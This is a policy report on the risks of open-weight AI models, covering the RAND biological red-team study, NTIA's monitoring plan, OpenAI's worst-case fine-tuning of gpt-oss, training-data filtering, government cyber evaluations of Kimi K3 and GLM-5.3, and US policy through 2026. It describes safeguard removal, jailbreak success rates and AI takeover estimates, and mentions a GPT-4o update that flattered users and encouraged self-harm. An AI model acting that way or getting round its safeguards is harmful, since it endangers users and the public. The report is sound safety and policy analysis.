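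In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked teams of researchers to play terrorists and other malicious actors planning a biological attack. The main experiment divided 12 teams of three people among four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed language models. The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Four biologists and four security experts then discussed the written plans and scored them from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, so a high operational score could not make up for a very low biological one.

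| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, which means a difference at least this large would occur about 64% of the time if the models had no effect. No team produced a plan that the experts considered satisfactory.

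With only 12 teams, however, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The scores in the table give a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8, which is decent evidence against a large improvement but little evidence for or against a small one. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that differences between the teams probably mattered more than access to a model. Walsh (2024), in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article on the limitations of such studies, quotes a much bolder conclusion from RAND's announcement of the results, that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack.

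The result is also hard to apply to open weights. Model A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. With open weights, they could have removed the refusals, as researchers cited by NTIA had done with a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. An additional team, skilled at getting around safeguards, earned the highest score, 5.24. But its members learned the biology mainly from academic papers, and their plan did not go through the formal discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

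This finding is now out of date because the experiment used models from the summer of 2023. Mouton and colleagues also did not measure how far those models were from being useful to an attacker. In a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. NTIA's sentence about uplift is therefore no reason to feel reassured about the much stronger models that have appeared since.

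### Three policies and one cell of a grid

NTIA considered three policies. The first was to restrict open weights through bans, export controls, licences or compulsory staged release. This would make misuse harder, but it would slow safety research and might drive investment abroad. It would also achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. The second was to accept or actively promote openness. This would burden developers least but leave officials poorly informed about new dangers. NTIA chose the third, which was to monitor the models and build the capacity to respond, although it expected this to be expensive.

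Monitoring would have three steps. First, the government would collect evidence by funding research, encouraging or requiring audits, and choosing indicators and thresholds for each risk. The audits would include closed models, because their current capabilities are a good guide to what open models will do later. Second, officials would evaluate the evidence by comparing the indicators with the thresholds and measuring what NTIA called the policymaking runway, the time between a capability appearing in closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. Commenters who estimated its current length put it between six months and a year and a half. Third, the government would act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It might restrict weights or take other measures, such as controlling laboratory materials or improving email filters.

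An appendix illustrates this with a grid for the risk that AI helps someone build a weapon. The columns show how much education a person needs to succeed with a model's help, from a doctorate down to none in particular, and the rows show how hard the materials are to get. If evaluators find that a person with a specialised master's degree could succeed using legally unrestricted materials from a specialist supplier, the grid lists two options. One is to restrict open weights and access to closed models for certain classes of model, and the other is to restrict the materials.

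The grid's answer depends on how much expertise success requires and how heavily the law already regulates the supplier. If success took a doctorate, the grid would offer only the restriction on materials. If the supplier were already heavily regulated, the grid would recommend no action for the person with the master's degree. But the grid leaves out whether an open model already has the capability. Both options are still available if evaluators find the capability in a closed model, but if they find it in an open one, restricting weights is too late to remove it and restricting materials is much better.

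### Would the warning come in time?

NTIA recommended monitoring, but it conceded that evidence justifying restrictions might arrive only after developers had released the dangerous models. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

The plan can work only if testers can detect a capability and the government can act on it within the runway. Suppose the runway is 12 months and testers need three to establish that a closed model is dangerous. If an agency then needs a year to write a rule, the rule comes three months too late. If the agency has agreed on the threshold and the response beforehand and needs only a month to act, it has eight months to spare. The most valuable part of NTIA's proposal is therefore its advice to settle thresholds and responses in advance. But NTIA set no thresholds, and it presented the grid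 only as an example of how decisions might work.

A capability may also first appear when someone modifies an open model, in which case testing closed models gives no warning. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA about Evo, an open model trained on genetic data. Within a month of its release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.

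NTIA's main reply to supporters of an immediate ban was that a ban would cut off the evidence needed to judge the risks. This is true of some evidence, since only wide release can show how many people will use a model and for what. But researchers can test whether a model could help someone plan an attack before its weights are released. The RAND teams used their models through a chat interface on a protected network. Vetted researchers could likewise try to remove a model's safeguards before its release. NTIA's argument therefore works against a general ban, but not against a short delay to test the few most capable models.

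The software company Databricks had argued that open weights should be allowed even for the most advanced models, and GitHub had argued that the available evidence did not justify restrictions. The NTIA report gave them the policy they wanted for the present, and gave more cautious groups a recommendation that the government prepare for a different one. I think this would have been a reasonable compromise for the models of 2024, except that the current policy required no action, while the preparation required money, staff and years of work.

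### Are model weights speech?

The Constitution might prevent even a well-prepared government from restricting open models. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits the government's power to restrict their publication and use. NTIA mentioned this objection in a single sentence and left the legal analysis to others.

The main precedent is a 1990s case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm, but the State Department refused permission under its export rules. A Lawfare article recounts that a district court held that both his academic paper and his source code were protected speech. Weights are a harder case because, unlike source code, they are not written by programmers in a language that other people can read.

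Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. One writer in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech", because they are models of expressive activity, and that laws restricting them should face the strictest review. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, takes the opposite view of models' outputs. A chatbot may give an opinion that its user and everyone at its developer reject, so it is hard to see whose speech that opinion is. The article still accepts that weights may have some First Amendment protection.

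This question was still open in 2026, when Trevino and Nikolich (2026) devoted a paper to it, *Securing the Weights*. That October, in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argued that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech. This seems sensible, since a court could otherwise strike the system down just when the government needed it. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film. Similar rules for weights would allow a short delay while experts tested a model, but the government would have to justify a longer one before a judge.

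## Open-weight releases since the report, from gpt-oss to Kimi K3

In August 2025 OpenAI, which had held back GPT-2 six years earlier, published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, OpenAI researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers had usually judged the risk of an open release by how often the model refused harmful requests, which doesn't measure the risk once an attacker has removed the refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, instead considered an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained gpt-oss-120b until it refused almost nothing, and trained it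 further in biology, with a web browser, and in hacking, on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

They compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High". In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the others. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it roughly equalled o3 and scored 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The extra training in hacking made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from bad time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up early, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. Developers were already working hard on these general skills, so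 the hacking result was the finding most likely to go out of date.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. Another open model already matched or nearly matched its scores on most of the biology tests, so the marginal risk looked small.

This is much better evidence than a count of refusals, although OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues admitted that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a better attacker might get more out of the model. They also altered only their own model, not its open-weight rivals, but this makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't undermine their conclusion. They were more worried that a series of releases, each adding little, could together bring open models to a High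 level. NTIA's test of marginal risk could also miss this cumulative increase.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts gpt-oss with an update to GPT-4o, a closed model. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month. Testing before an open release therefore has to account for training methods that have not yet been invented.

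### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

A model trained to refuse a request can still contain the knowledge needed to answer it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep such knowledge out of models by filtering their training text. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document with two or more terms from a list of words associated with biological threats, which was about 8% of the main training text. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

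They then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of biology papers over 10,000 steps. University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* puts this at up to 25,000 papers. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models were still substantially resistant to this training after all 10,000. The filtered models also did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not weaken the filter's effect, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful text. Filtering therefore also protects against users removing safeguards by accident.

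The main limit of filtering was that models could still use the missing material when it was supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

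O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it without the model. This is true of a single fact, but less so of a long project in which a model might draw on dozens of papers. Their test also measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack, and it used models far smaller than today's best.

OpenAI had less success with a milder version of the idea. The company roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without that cut. Perhaps the remaining material was enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, think filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders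 need much the same skills.

### How far open models trail closed ones at hacking

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this gap. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best recent open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

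AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
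| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network attack than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the strongest closed models, so the estimate describes only the best open model on each test. The simulated network also had no one defending it. However, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6.

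This gap is NTIA's lead time for making policy. A four-month gap would leave no time to spare even if testing took only three months and the government responded in one.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 after Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Both governments therefore had results before the release, which could not be undone, but neither could tell Moonshot how to respond to the results.

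Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On a second test, based on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measured ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get those models to do.

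AISI had warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview, the big advance Anthropic announced in April 2026. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on software by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

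During its head start, Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. This is the strongest argument so far for a delay, because defenders had a specific use for the time. But the flaws still had to be fixed, and anyone who hadn't installed the fixes by the time GLM-5.3 came out had lost the benefit.

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China cites public accounts that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is much closer to a documented case of serious harm involving an open-weight model than anything that followed the LLaMA leak. Whether open weights made the difference depends on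 whether the attacker ran a private copy or used a hosted service, and whether a closed model would have refused to help.

### Published weights that few people can run

At half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 TB, about 360 times as much as the compressed LLaMA 7B that people ran on laptops in 2023. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 GB of memory, so just holding the weights takes ten of them. Someone could keep part of the model on slower storage, but each answer would take much longer.

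Nobody can recall such a file, but most people who want to use it will have to pay a company to run it for them. That company has much the same control over its customers as the developer of a closed model does. Airbnb, for instance, told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

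An episode in June 2026 showed how strong this kind of control can be. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its closed models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide. No order could have cut off every user of GLM-5.3, because its weights are public. The episode also gives businesses a reason to prefer open weights, since a business with its own copy of a model would have kept working.

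Control over hosting has gaps. A criminal can rent the chips and run the model without telling the owner why, or use a provider in a country where the authorities don't care. A foreign government can buy its own hardware. The protection also shrinks as smaller models improve. Many university researchers can't afford the hardware to study the full Kimi K3 on their own machines, so the model's size reduces the benefits of publication as well as the risks.

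### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths and benefits

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has tried to compare those benefits and risks in numbers. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, posted soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, he considered open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that releasing them would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than keeping them closed with good safeguards.

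Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thought the models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total requires an increase of about 0.3 points or some deadlier pandemics. He called the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many competent would-be bioterrorists there are.

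At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large. If nothing else were at stake, he would consider such a release harmful.

But Greenblatt put the chance that AI systems eventually take over from humans at roughly 30%, and thought AI might kill 20% of humanity in expectation. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study how models work and how to control them, and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thought this probably reduced the larger risk by enough to outweigh the deaths from misuse.

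Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so a year of open release would break even if it lowered that number by one part in 16,000, an effect too small to measure. If release instead raised the risk by the same amount, for example by helping more groups build powerful AI, it would double the harm. Greenblatt acknowledged that open weights could speed up AI development in this way, but he judged the net effect to be good.

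A commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones, which developers could publish at less risk. Greenblatt replied that he expected larger models to become more useful as tools improved, though he saw a substantial chance that further open releases would hardly matter. Casper and colleagues have since cited independent safety research on DeepSeek R1, which was close to the best models of its time. This somewhat supports Greenblatt's view, but it doesn't show how much the research reduced the risk.

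Greenblatt did not recommend releasing these models. He called it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and said that a company doing so on its own authority would be acting aggressively. But he advised people mainly worried about AI takeover not to campaign against such releases. He expected to change his mind about more capable models, particularly ones that could speed up progress in AI algorithms by half or copy themselves and survive without human help. He also thought the benefits of open weights would be much smaller if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models. In the meantime, he wanted laboratories to screen DNA orders more strictly and developers to filter virology out of the training data, which might cut the risk by half or two-thirds.

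### American policy in 2025 and 2026

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had required the NTIA report. That July his administration published an AI Action Plan that encouraged open-weight models, partly because American ones could become the world's standard. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models' weights.

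Some officials already wanted to restrict Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with listed firms. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Other officials, who feared that regulation would stifle innovation, stopped both plans.

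Kimi K3 revived the dispute in July 2026. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and other companies published a letter asking policymakers to support open-weight models. Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that wider use of such models could increase Nvidia's chip sales. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed a letter against regulating open weights, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The Decoder also cited a New York Times report that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a general ban, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models.

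Anthropic's public position was different, though not necessarily inconsistent with that report, since a company could oppose a general ban and still lobby against particular competitors. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed, and limits on chip exports and on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A White House official had accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's models.

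One test of a safety reason is whether it would apply equally to an American model with the same abilities. The danger that criminals will use the model to break into banks would apply equally, but dependence on China would not. The complaint about distillation concerns how a developer made the model, not what a stranger can do with it. Low prices hurt OpenAI and Anthropic wherever the model comes from, but harm to competitors is not a reason to protect the public from the model.

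By this standard, the review system the administration introduced in August is hard to justify on safety grounds. It was a voluntary check of the most advanced new models, and American open-weight models were reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Yet irreversible releases most need a check beforehand. The government had still not published the rules in October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models they covered.

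*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the administration had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. Listing a company would not necessarily keep its models out of circulation. Z.ai was already on the list, and anyone could still download GLM-5.3. In November, Reuters reported that officials were considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Such a rule might embarrass a company like Airbnb, but it would not affect criminals' use of the models. Two days later, the House committees published their report, which recommended building American alternatives and finding out where companies were using Chinese models. At the start of December 2026, the United States had no general ban on publishing open weights or on using Chinese ones.

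China's government has promoted open models. The House committees, which are hostile to Beijing, quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who described cheap exports as a way to create lasting dependence. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that it opposed politicising trade and technology. Beijing's support may have limits, since it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it restricts access, foreign users will still have the weights they have already downloaded.
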